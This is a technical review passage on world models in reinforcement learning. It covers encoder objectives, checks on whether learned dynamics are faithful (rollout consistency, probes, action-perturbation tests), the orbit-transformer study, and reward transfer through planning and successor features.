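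In periodic environments, AC-State's inverse model may fail to separate some states no matter how many steps ahead it is trained on. One example from Levine and colleagues amounts to a robot that chooses between a left and a right loop at a depot, visits two stops and returns. The inverse model is given the number of steps that have passed, so it can identify the choice without distinguishing the loop's first stop from its second. The encoder therefore merges the two stops into one latent state, which is followed sometimes by a stop and sometimes by the depot. Levine and colleagues' method, ACDF, adds a forward loss that penalises this uncertainty. In a periodic maze, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs and AC-State in 1. In an ordinary maze, both succeeded every time. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases", since AC-State works if even one state allows the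 agent to stay put.

The number of steps also matters in continuous systems. A push changes the cart's velocity in the next step but its position only in the step after that. The encoder can drop the position under both losses, because one-step inverse prediction needs only the two velocities and predicting the next velocity doesn't require the position either. Toso and colleagues predict a sequence of H actions from the first and last latent states. For a linear system whose actions vary freely, they prove that if the sequence can be recovered exactly, the encoder keeps every state direction that actions can reach within H steps. For the cart, H = 2 covers both position and velocity. Exact recovery needs at least H latent coordinates for each component of the action, so the theorem is only a guide for long sequences.

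On CartPole, the new loss raised the success rate of a linear feedback controller from 0% to 100%. Planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least 90% of trials without it, so the original encoder had kept at least some information about the pole. On a simulated walker, planning with models trained with the new loss moved the robot forward 9.15 metres on average, compared with less than 1 metre for models trained with SIGReg. These figures come from ten trials each, and the encoder received sensor readings as well as images.

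Encoders trained by inverse prediction also neglect things that the agent does not directly control. In a test by Ivashkov and colleagues with one dot that the actions moved and another that moved at random, the encoder ignored the random dot, as intended. On Push-T, however, a linear readout of the block's orientation from their model's latent states had an R² of 0.66, compared with 0.93 for a model trained with SIGReg. The agent moves the block only by touching it, so the block adds little to predicting most actions, even though the task is to move it. Planning success was still about the same for both models. An encoder for a driving task would neglect a traffic light even more, because the light's colour carries no information about how the car moved.

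Differences in dynamics between tasks cause another problem. From rest, a half push on the light cart and a full push on the heavy one both produce a velocity of 0.05, so the inverse model cannot identify the push without information about the mass. If the laboratory filmed the light cart in daylight and the heavy one under the lamp, the colour of the lighting indicates the mass. The encoder can then reduce the inverse error by keeping that colour, which is the spurious variable it should remove. Ivashkov and colleagues warn of a similar effect within one task, where a biased policy makes part of the background correlate with the actions.

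Schmidt and colleagues give their encoder three frames because a single frame usually doesn't show velocity. They use no inverse model, and their forward model predicts the rate of change of the latent state. They train it on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, over which an error in velocity grows into a large error in position. Their one-step baselines scored at most 12 out of 1,000 on a pendulum and 104 on Reacher, while the better of their two multi-step models scored 826 on the pendulum and 895 on Reacher. Long rollouts do not exclude the constant encoder, so the loss still needs a term to prevent collapse.

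### Choosing an objective

The choice of method depends first on whether the later rewards are known. If the agent will always pursue the training reward, predicting that reward is the most direct way to keep the information that matters, and bisimulation can discard the rest. In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, two models trained with rewards scored about 900 on cartpole from images, while the best model trained without rewards scored 232. The reward-trained models also collected their own data during training, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

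If later rewards are unknown, the best-supported choice is to combine forward and inverse prediction, both over several steps, with a term such as SIGReg, and to give the encoder a few consecutive frames. When Toso and colleagues tried this combination on CartPole, all three of their controllers succeeded. The predictions should span enough steps for an action to affect every variable that a later task might reward. If something the agent can't control matters, like the traffic light, the loss needs another term that depends on it, such as image reconstruction or a direct prediction of the light's colour.

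When tasks differ in appearance, varying the lighting independently of everything else, including the policy, should come before any invariance penalty. A task classifier is reasonable only if the agent visits similar states in each task. IRM is hard to recommend for a handful of tasks, since neither the theory nor the Cheetah experiment supports using it with so few. When tasks differ in their dynamics, both the forward and the inverse model should receive the task parameter, or an estimate of it, so that the encoder does not need to use background features as a substitute.

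These losses cannot be used to choose between encoders, because each encoder defines its own prediction targets. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has a forward loss of zero, even though it discards all information about the state. It is better to compare encoders on a few hundred held-out images with measured positions and velocities.

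## Checking that a learned model has captured the shared dynamics

A badly wrong world model can still produce a high reward and a low one-step prediction error, which are the usual evidence that a model works. In "go right", the best action is always a full push to the right, so an agent can earn the highest possible reward with a model that is wrong about everything else. Even exact values may reveal little about the dynamics. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal. The value of a cell is γᵈ, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. Two cells at the same distance have the same value, so it is impossible to tell from the values which of them a move leads to.

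A model with a low one-step error can still be far off over many steps, because small mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model of the light cart has a drag factor of 0.94 instead of 0.95. At v = 1 its prediction is off by 0.01, which is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of, say, 0.05. But under a constant full push the real cart settles at a speed of 2, while the model predicts 1.67. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers train models to predict the next state but then use them to choose actions, and found that accurate predictions do not always go with good actions.

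A model that predicts latent states can get worse while its prediction error falls. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, took a joint-embedding model and removed the term that keeps its latent states spread out. The representation collapsed, and the prediction error five model steps ahead fell by four orders of magnitude, while planning success fell on every task.

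### Multi-step rollouts

A better test is a rollout, in which the model receives a starting state and a recorded sequence of actions, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what a perfect model would do in a deterministic environment. Let zₜ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the observations and actions up to time t, and let f̂ be the learned transition function. The model is faithful if, after some initial number of steps, two conditions hold:

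- f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁, so predicting in latent space gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding what happens.
- If two latent states are equal, the true states behind them are equal.

A constant encoder meets the first condition and fails the second. To measure the first, they use latent rollout consistency:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H),

where ẑ_H is the prediction after H steps without new observations and z_H is the encoding of what really happened. They compute R² across episodes for each latent coordinate and average the results, giving more weight to coordinates that vary more. An LRC of 100% is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

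Because each model has its own latent space, they checked LRC against rollouts decoded into physical variables. Across models and environments, LRC had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the measure computed from those rollouts, compared with 0.78 for cosine similarity and 0.71 for Euclidean distance.

A low LRC does not identify which part of the model is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise only to the encoder, while the planner used the true CartPole simulator as its transition function. LRC fell sharply, although the dynamics were exact and the reward could stay high. R² also depends on how much the states vary. A typical velocity error of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.99 if the velocities have a standard deviation of 0.5, but an R² of 0 if it is 0.05, so the error in physical units is worth reporting too.

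### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting reward. TD-MPC2 also learns from reward but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, using SIGReg to prevent collapse, with a planner added after training. The tasks were Pendulum and CartPole, where the agent must swing a pole up and balance it, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target. For each task, they trained four copies of every model on the simulator's state variables and four on images. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes per task, each with 100 steps of random actions.

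LRC did not reliably indicate return. On CartPole with state inputs, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 83% at 30 steps and a return of 878. A version that received one image and the true velocities had an LRC of 5% at 30 steps, but its return was 865. LeWM with images had an LRC of 97% at 10 steps and a return of 151. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than 10 steps, so accurate short rollouts were not enough for a high return.

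Models trained on images generally predicted less accurately than models trained on states. At 10 steps on CartPole, TD-MPC2's LRC fell from 97% with state inputs to 30% with images, and DreamerV3's fell from 95% to 64%. Averaged over the models, image-based rollouts soon approached the accuracy of a baseline that predicts no change.

A model needs to be accurate only where its policy goes, and random actions may lead elsewhere. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the analysis on each agent's own trajectories, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM with images on Reacher. Some of the drop may come from the metric, because a policy that keeps a pole balanced leaves little variation for R² to explain. Even so, the results give no evidence that the models were accurate on these trajectories.

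### Decoding the physical state

One can test the second condition of faithfulness by freezing the world model and training a small network, called a probe, to predict each physical variable from the latent state. The probe's errors should be measured on held-out episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are too similar to split between training and testing.

In the study of the three world models, probes recovered positions well from both kinds of input, with errors mostly 0–7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Velocity errors were 3–22% of the control's and were consistently larger for models trained on images. Adding the true velocities to the image input raised TD-MPC2's LRC on CartPole from 30% to 81% at 10 steps. It did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because only one of that model's two internal state estimates received the velocities.

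Decoding can also reveal a failure that rollouts miss, because a model can predict its own latent states fairly well even when they leave out a variable that the agent needs. When LeWM received a single frame, its velocity error was about 130% of the control's, so the latent state contained essentially no velocity information. Its LRC at 10 steps was still 79%.

Missing velocities were only part of the problem with images. Training can also fail to find the dynamics when the observations contain enough information. In another CartPole experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through zero to three layers of a fixed, invertible network before the encoder saw it. The network preserved all the information in the state, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer, and LRC fell as they added layers.

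Probing doesn't test the transition function. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the simulator's transitions and left the encoder unchanged, decoding stayed perfect while the planner's reward fell. A probe can also decode information that the transition function never uses. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which one edits the hidden state once and checks whether the model continues along the intended trajectory. For the cart, one could change the latent state so that the decoded velocity goes from 1 to −1. If the transition function uses that velocity, the decoded position should start to move left.

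### Actions the policy would not take

All the checks so far can use recorded trajectories, in which the state may largely determine the action. The model fitted to the "go right" expert, in which the track is sloped and pushes have no effect, would pass every check on more data from that expert. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in trained world models. Models that had learned from demonstrations of pushing a block did badly when the new goal was to avoid it. The dynamics were the same, and the individual states and actions were within the training range, but the demonstrations rarely combined them in the ways the new goal required. Prediction and planning also got worse in models given the true state, so poor vision could not fully explain the failure.

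A direct test starts twice from the same state, changes the action slightly the second time, and compares the change in the outcome with the change that the model predicts. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure the relative error

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the true change and Δ̂ the predicted one. For the cart, the sloping-track model predicts no change, so its AP is 1. A model that mistakes the light cart for the heavy one predicts half the true change on the next step and scores 0.5. A model with the right push effect that adds 0.02 to every velocity scores 0, because the constant error cancels.

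Gaggar and colleagues retrained TD-MPC2's transition function on three data sets of 100,000 interactions each. Training on an expert's actions and training on noisy versions of those actions gave similar state errors. But the model trained on noisy actions predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% more accurately when the robot pushed a cube and 48% more accurately when it inserted a peg. Data spread evenly over the workspace gave the worst results on both measures, probably because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover it.

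Min and colleagues extend the comparison to many action sequences from one starting state. The mean squared error then splits exactly into the error in the average outcome and the error in how outcomes differ from that average. Suppose that, from rest, a full push right leads to a velocity of 0.1 and a full push left leads to −0.1. For the right and left pushes respectively, model A predicts 0.3 and 0.1, and model B predicts −0.05 and 0.05. A has the larger mean squared error (0.04 against 0.0225), but it correctly ranks the right push above the left when the goal is to go right, while B reverses the order. If the goal is instead a velocity of exactly 0.1, A also ranks the pushes wrongly, because it predicts that the left push will produce that velocity.

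Across four model families and four tasks, the error in the average was larger than the error in the differences between actions in 14 of 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences still improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the average. In a separate study of LeWM, correcting the average helped more on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which error matters more. Predicting responses to actions more accurately may not improve control. Min and colleagues trained 72 models with several objectives, and some improved measures of action response without a confirmed gain in planning success.

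Exact resets are easy in a simulator but hard on a real robot, where careful repositioning and repeated trials are usually the best substitute. For test actions, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends including those chosen by policies optimised inside the learned model. Optimisation pushes these policies towards behaviour the model overrates, so they can expose errors that random perturbations miss.

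### Held-out tasks inside and outside the training range

Accurate responses in the training tasks do not show how the model handles a new value of the task parameter. Tests are easier when the new value lies inside the training range. For example, *OneWorld* (2026) withholds the values 0.25 and 0.75 of each physical factor from training, then tests worlds in which both factors take withheld values. A model with the wrong formula may nearly pass such a test, as with the cart of mass 1.5.

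Harder tests use physical parameters outside the training range. *DreamSAC* (2026) draws some training environments from the lower 80% of a range of masses, damping and friction, and the test environments from the upper 20%. Other tests use one standard value for training and then change it, for example by raising a block's mass from 2 to 10 kilograms. A model trained on a single value can succeed only through assumptions built into it or by adapting during the test.

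*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its model gravity as an input. The model was trained on falling two-dimensional shapes, with gravity drawn from a Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, and tested on 44-frame rollouts at 25 gravity values from −2 to 10. To isolate the error added by the rollout, the paper subtracts the probe's error on real frames from its error on predicted frames. For squares, the resulting errors in position, velocity and rotation were 31–48% lower than those of DINO-WM, a model built on a frozen image encoder. These averages combine gravities near the training values with others far from them, so the errors at each value are more informative. The comparison with DINO-WM also does not show whether the error is small enough for a given use.

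A learned model may wrongly apply the training law to every new value. For example, it might treat a cart of mass 3 as if its mass were 2. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) describes this failure as common in learned simulators. In its experiments, two models correctly predicted the motion of an unseen mixture of charges, but only the one that treated charge as a separate factor extrapolated the law, for instance to a charge of the opposite sign. Testing a model on new combinations of familiar values therefore doesn't show whether it can handle values outside the training range.

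### Planning with the dynamics model alone

The last check removes the components that could compensate for bad dynamics. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead, with help from a learned policy, and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy heads and froze the rest. Their planner searched for action sequences whose predicted latent states, decoded by a probe, came closest to a physical goal such as an upright, motionless pole. It took the first action of the best sequence, then planned again.

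With state inputs, planning with the dynamics alone reached a return of about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, as high as the complete agent's, though the planner needed to look 20 to 50 steps ahead. With images, the return levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, well below the complete agent's. The removed heads had been making up for inaccurate dynamics. According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This is true under the strict definition, which requires an LRC of 100%, but TD-MPC2 with state inputs clearly had dynamics that a planner could use.

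This test can be too easy. In Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough for a return of about 950, so success did not require accurate long rollouts. Replanning at every step also limits the effect of errors late in a rollout, which may be why the image-based models did as well as they did.

Failure is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the planner's measure of distance to the goal. The probe may be unreliable on predicted latent states unlike those it was trained on. For planners that measure distance in latent space, a state separated from the goal by a wall can look close to it. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added multi-step prediction and a learned estimate of which states are reachable in the available time. Success on a task with a wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%.

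Replacing one component at a time with ground truth can show which component is at fault. Min and colleagues scored the same action sequences first with LeWM's predicted outcomes and then with its encodings of the real outcomes. On Reacher, the rank correlation between the planner's cost and the true distance from the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98, so the predictions were at fault. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with the real outcomes, so better dynamics would not have helped. *pico-WAM* (2026) applies a similar test to a compact robot model. Scoring the learned policy's proposed actions with exact simulator costs substantially improved control.

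### Thirty tasks, and theorems about general agents

Training on more tasks may not be enough to make a model learn the dynamics properly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined a released version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained from state inputs on 30 tasks with 11 bodies. Across the tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated (Spearman ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward but had an LRC close to zero.

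With 30 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for this correlation is roughly −0.45 to 0.26, which excludes a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Many agents were also near the maximum reward, which left less variation in reward to correlate with. LRC fell as the number of state variables rose (ρ = −0.53), and in walking robots, contact between the feet and the ground can soon turn a tiny error into a very different trajectory. A model with an LRC near zero after 30 steps may therefore still predict the first few steps usefully, but it can't be used for long plans.

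These results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent able to pursue many deep goals must contain a model of its environment. The theorem concerns information recoverable from the policy, while LRC tests only one network, the latent transition function. The policy or value function could contain an accurate model that this network lacks. The agents in the study also fall well short of the theorem's premise, since most learned a single task and the 30-task model had fewer than three tasks per body on average.

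Letcher and colleagues provide evidence that value functions can contain such a model. Their method, P-learning, holds an agent's values, policy and rewards fixed and searches for the transition function that best satisfies the Bellman equation, which links the value of each action to the reward and the value of the next state. They prove that when the values are exact and the environment is finite and deterministic, one generic reward function is enough to determine the dynamics. "Generic" excludes coincidences such as the maze's equal distances. A stochastic environment generally requires at least as many goals as states.

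In practice, fewer goals sufficed. A model extracted from an agent trained on four goals in Reacher was accurate enough to train new policies for reaching particular angular velocities, although the original goals concerned only positions. Across the agents tested, performance and the accuracy of the extracted model had a rank correlation of 0.98. This is consistent with the earlier −0.11 because the two studies measured models in different parts of the agent. Applying P-learning to TD-MPC2's value function would show whether it contains the missing dynamics. Even if it does, a planner that uses the latent transition function won't benefit from them until someone extracts them.

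### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

A model can also predict almost perfectly within one family of problems without generalising from the variables that govern those problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

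To find out whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. An ordinary probe asks whether information about the state is present. This one asks whether the model relies on the state when it learns something new from a little data. It has three steps:

1. Generate many small data sets in which the output is a function of the true state (here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities).
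2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each data set.
3. Check whether the copies give related predictions for inputs with similar states and unrelated ones for inputs with different states, compared with an oracle that receives the state directly.

The transformer did poorly across 100 such data sets. It often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

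Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure found the correct law every time for the oracle.

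They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. The evidence that it lacks Newton's law is strong, but finding five formulas does not prove that it has five laws. As the text describes the experiment, one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may find a different poor approximation in each sample. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer had to infer them from positions that barely reveal them. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, yet the force on it is proportional to its mass. This disadvantage does not so easily explain why three of the five formulas omit the distance, which the positions do reveal.

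Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn just enough of the state for their training task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, its board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. Similarly, an encoder trained on one reward may keep only what that reward requires. Models that did better on the inductive bias probe also transferred better to new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

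### What repaired the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to three missing assumptions. The first was spatial smoothness. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate representation for each bin, so the representations of neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, the best linear map from these representations to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, too inaccurate for calculating distances. Using far fewer bins helped, and continuous coordinates removed the problem.

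Continuous coordinates caused errors to build up in long rollouts, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the model stable. With continuous coordinates and this noise, the model predicted well, but it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, rather than calculating a force.

The remaining assumption was temporal locality, meaning that the next position depends only on the recent past. When the model was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The model with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by that accuracy would have picked the model that represented force less cleanly.

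The repair applies to a simpler problem than the original. In Liu and colleagues' data, a single planet orbits a sun whose gravitational strength is the same in every trajectory, so the dynamics never change and two positions are enough to predict the next. If the sun's mass varied, two positions would show the planet's velocity but not its acceleration, and the model would need at least a third to estimate the mass. A context of two is therefore too short for a family of tasks with a hidden parameter. Liu and colleagues also tested their model with linear probes, not with the inductive bias probe that the original model failed. They speculate that a force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

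### From symptoms to the next check

Several of these failures look the same in a single score, so the table lists each symptom with the check most likely to distinguish its causes.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Very low latent error, poor planning | Collapsed encoder, or misleading latent distances | Decode positions and velocities, then plan with a cost on the decoded state |
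| Good one-step predictions, drifting rollouts | Small biases that accumulate, or poor velocity estimates | Plot the error in physical units at each step and decode velocity |
| Positions decode well, velocities badly | Too few frames, or an encoder that drops motion | Supply the true velocities and repeat the rollouts |
| All variables decode well, rollouts still fail | Wrong transition function, or small encoder errors that grow | Train a transition model on the true state and compare its rollouts |
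| Accurate for recorded actions, wrong for changed ones | Training actions that follow the state too closely | Try several actions from the same start, then collect data with random actions |
| Accurate in training tasks, wrong at new parameter values | Model ignores the parameter, or has the wrong formula for its effect | Vary only the parameter input, and test values on both sides of the training range |
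| High reward, low LRC | Policy and value heads that compensate, or states that hardly vary | Check the error in physical units, then plan with the dynamics alone |
| Accurate predictions, a different law from each sample | Reliance on local patterns, or inputs that do not determine the quantity | Give an oracle only what the inputs reveal and repeat the extraction |

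## Transferring to a new reward when the dynamics stay the same

Suppose an agent has an accurate model of the light cart and receives a new reward for holding a speed of 0.5. It still has to turn the model into actions. It could search the model for a good sequence of pushes every time it acts. If it has stored where each of its old policies leads in the long run, it could combine those policies to suit the new reward. Or it could learn policies for a huge range of rewards in advance and select one when the new reward arrives. Searching the model needs the most computation at test time, while selecting a learned policy needs almost none but requires much harder training.

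### Replanning with the learned model

To plan for a new reward with the same transition model, the agent needs only a way to score predicted states under that reward. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a latent transition model on recorded trajectories without rewards. Their method, PLDM, searches for actions whose predicted latent states stay close to the encoding of a goal image, takes the first action and plans again. For a new task, avoiding a pursuer, they changed only the sign of the cost, so that the planner maximised the distance.

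On this task PLDM did better than HILP, which learns a policy that can move in any direction of a latent space. HILP was better at the original task of reaching a goal in another room. With three million transitions of good data, HILP succeeded every time and PLDM in 79.6% of trials. When no training trajectory passed through the door between the rooms, HILP still succeeded every time and PLDM in 34.4% of trials. But PLDM needed less data, reaching almost 50% with a few thousand transitions. The evidence for PLDM's advantage on new rewards comes from one new task in a simple navigation environment.

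Evaluation was also about 100 times slower with planning than with a trained policy. A planner that compares 500 sequences of 20 pushes makes 10,000 predictions for every real push.

A shared model becomes more useful as the number of tasks grows. *World Action Planner* compares a planner with a learner that imitates experts, each given K training episodes spread over C tasks. The planner's loss on every task falls in proportion to 1/√K, regardless of the number of tasks, because each transition is informative about all of them. The imitator gets only about K/C demonstrations per task. For any imitator, there is a family of tasks on which its average loss is at least of order HSC/K, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps. This lower bound is capped at order H.

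The imitator's bound falls faster with K, so the planner has a provable advantage only when there are very many tasks. For a target loss ε and A actions, the threshold is of order H⁴SA/ε. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, that is 400,000 tasks, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the planner is given each task's reward. If it has to learn every reward separately, it incurs the same penalty for extra tasks as the imitator.

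### Does one world model serve many rewards?

The robot experiments in *World Action Planner* are more encouraging than this threshold suggests. The system uses a video world model to predict the results of actions, and a vision-language model to propose actions and judge the predicted results. It was trained on single tasks, such as moving one object, and then tested on five tasks that each combined two of them. It succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 9.6% for π0.5, a robot policy trained by imitation. The imitation policies often completed the first task and then stopped, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next.

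A more informative comparison is with the same system without the world model, which succeeded in 42% of trials. Imagining outcomes added 30 percentage points, and the vision-language model and learned grasping skills account for much of the remaining success. The full system scored 78% on two entirely new tasks, but the world model had first trained on 50 exploratory trajectories from the new environment, so this result is more evidence of fast learning than of reusing old dynamics.

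*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tests DreamZero, a robot model that predicts video and actions together, on ten tasks absent from its pretraining. DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, compared with 16.3% for pretrained baselines that predict only actions. But the tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces, and irons and laces have their own dynamics, so these tests change more than the reward.

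A world model trained on one reward may not suit another. To address this, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the predicted reward depend only on a set of symbolic variables within the latent state. A user can then define a new reward over the same symbols, and the agent can adapt without further interaction with the environment. However, the user has to choose symbols that cover the later rewards.

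Together, these results support reusing a world model when the new task recombines familiar movements, but they do not show that training on many tasks makes a model accurate for any reward. For example, the block-pushing models in *AnyGoal* failed when only the goal changed.

### Successor features

An agent can avoid long searches if it stores the long-run results of its old policies in a form that suits many rewards. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every reward in the family is a weighted sum of the same features:

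r(s,a,s') = φ(s,a,s') · w.

All tasks share the features φ and differ only in their weights w. For the cart, we can use φ = (v², v, 1), where v is the new velocity. The "go right" task then has w = (0, 1, 0). The "hold 0.5" task penalizes the squared distance from a velocity of 0.5, so its reward is −(v − 0.5)² = −v² + v − 0.25, which gives w = (−1, 1, −0.25).

Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Because w is constant within a task, it can be moved outside the expectation:

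Q^π(s,a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s,a) · w.

The vector ψ^π(s,a) contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of the features under π. They satisfy a Bellman equation,

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s,a,s') + γψ^π(s',π(s')) ],

so any standard method for learning values can learn them by treating each feature as a reward. When a new task arrives, the agent can evaluate an old policy with one dot product per action. If it does not know w, it can estimate w by regressing observed rewards on the features.

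### Combining old policies

Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, uses these values to choose actions. In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s,a) · w.

Suppose an agent has two old policies and the new weights are w = (0.2, 0.9). In the current state, policy 1 has ψ(left) = (5, 0) and ψ(right) = (3, 1), while policy 2 has ψ(left) = (1, 2) and ψ(right) = (0, 4). The values in the new task are:

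| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5 |
| Policy 2 | 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.0 | 0 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 |

The best values are 2.0 for left and 3.6 for right, so the agent goes right. With w = (0.9, 0.2), they would be 4.5 and 2.9, so it would go left.

The agent repeats the comparison in every state, and the policy with the highest value can differ from state to state, so the combined policy can outperform all the old ones. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimated value is within ε of the true value, the combined policy is worse than the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1−γ) in any state, which means it is never worse when the estimates are exact.

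The GPI policy may still be far from optimal. Suppose the light cart has learned only "always push right" and "always push left", and the new task is "hold 0.5" with γ = 0.9. Starting from rest, the cart settles at a speed of about 0.06 under GPI. At each step the agent evaluates its next push as if it will push fully right at every later step, so it keeps the speed low, which is the best start for a cart about to accelerate to 2. The squared error is about 0.2 per step, much better than the eventual 2.25 under "always push right", but the cart never reaches the target speed. Adding a third policy that holds a speed near 0.5 would help far more than adding another version of "always push right".

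The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues measures how close the old tasks need to be. If each old policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, then

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · ( φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ),

where Q* is the optimal value in the new task and φmax is the greatest length of the feature vector. In the example with two policies, suppose they were optimal for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearer of these is 0.22 from (0.2, 0.9). With γ = 0.9, φmax = 1 and exact values, the loss is at most 4.5. No value in this task can exceed 9.2, so the guarantee says something, but not much.

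In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picked up objects of three classes and tried to reach a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave each class a new random reward between −1 and 1. Agents with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method that itself earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. They kept this advantage when they learned the features φ from data on the first 20 tasks. Learned features led to good performance sooner than exact ones, perhaps because they were active in more states and gave a denser learning signal.

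In another experiment, an agent trained to move a two-jointed arm to 4 of 12 targets also improved on the other eight. However, its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so it had features for the test rewards from the start, which a real application may not provide. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) relaxes the need for such features by extending the method to rewards that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly, and it uses the rewards of past tasks as features.

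### When the transition functions differ slightly

Successor features separate out the reward but still mix the dynamics with the policy, because ψ^π is an expectation over trajectories, which depend on both T and π. For "always push right" from rest, the velocity component of ψ is twice as large on the light cart as on the heavy one, and "always push left" reverses its sign. If the agent uses the light cart's ψ on the heavy cart, new reward weights cannot correct the error. With a transition model that includes mass, the agent only has to change the mass, but with successor features it needs new values of ψ in every state for every stored policy.

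Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, published in September, add a description of the dynamics. They assume that the transition function is also a weighted sum of known features, with weights p for the new task and pⱼ for each old one. Their method learns a matrix τⱼ(s,a) for each old task and estimates values as

Q(s,a) ≈ pᵀ τⱼ(s,a) w.

This estimate uses the new dynamics for the first transition but the old dynamics for all later ones, so it is exact only if the two are the same. Let κⱼ be an upper bound on the L1 distance between the new transition function and the one in old task j, and let ρ be the largest error in the learned matrices. The loss from GPI is then at most

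(2/(1−γ)) · [ φmax · minⱼ( ‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1−γ) ) + γφmax‖w‖ · maxⱼ κⱼ/(1−γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ].

If all the old tasks share the new task's dynamics, every κⱼ is zero and the bound has the same form as the one for rewards alone. The term with minⱼ is small if at least one old task is similar to the new one in both reward and dynamics. The term with maxⱼ is small only if all the old tasks have similar dynamics to the new one, because a badly evaluated old policy can appear to have the highest value and determine the action.

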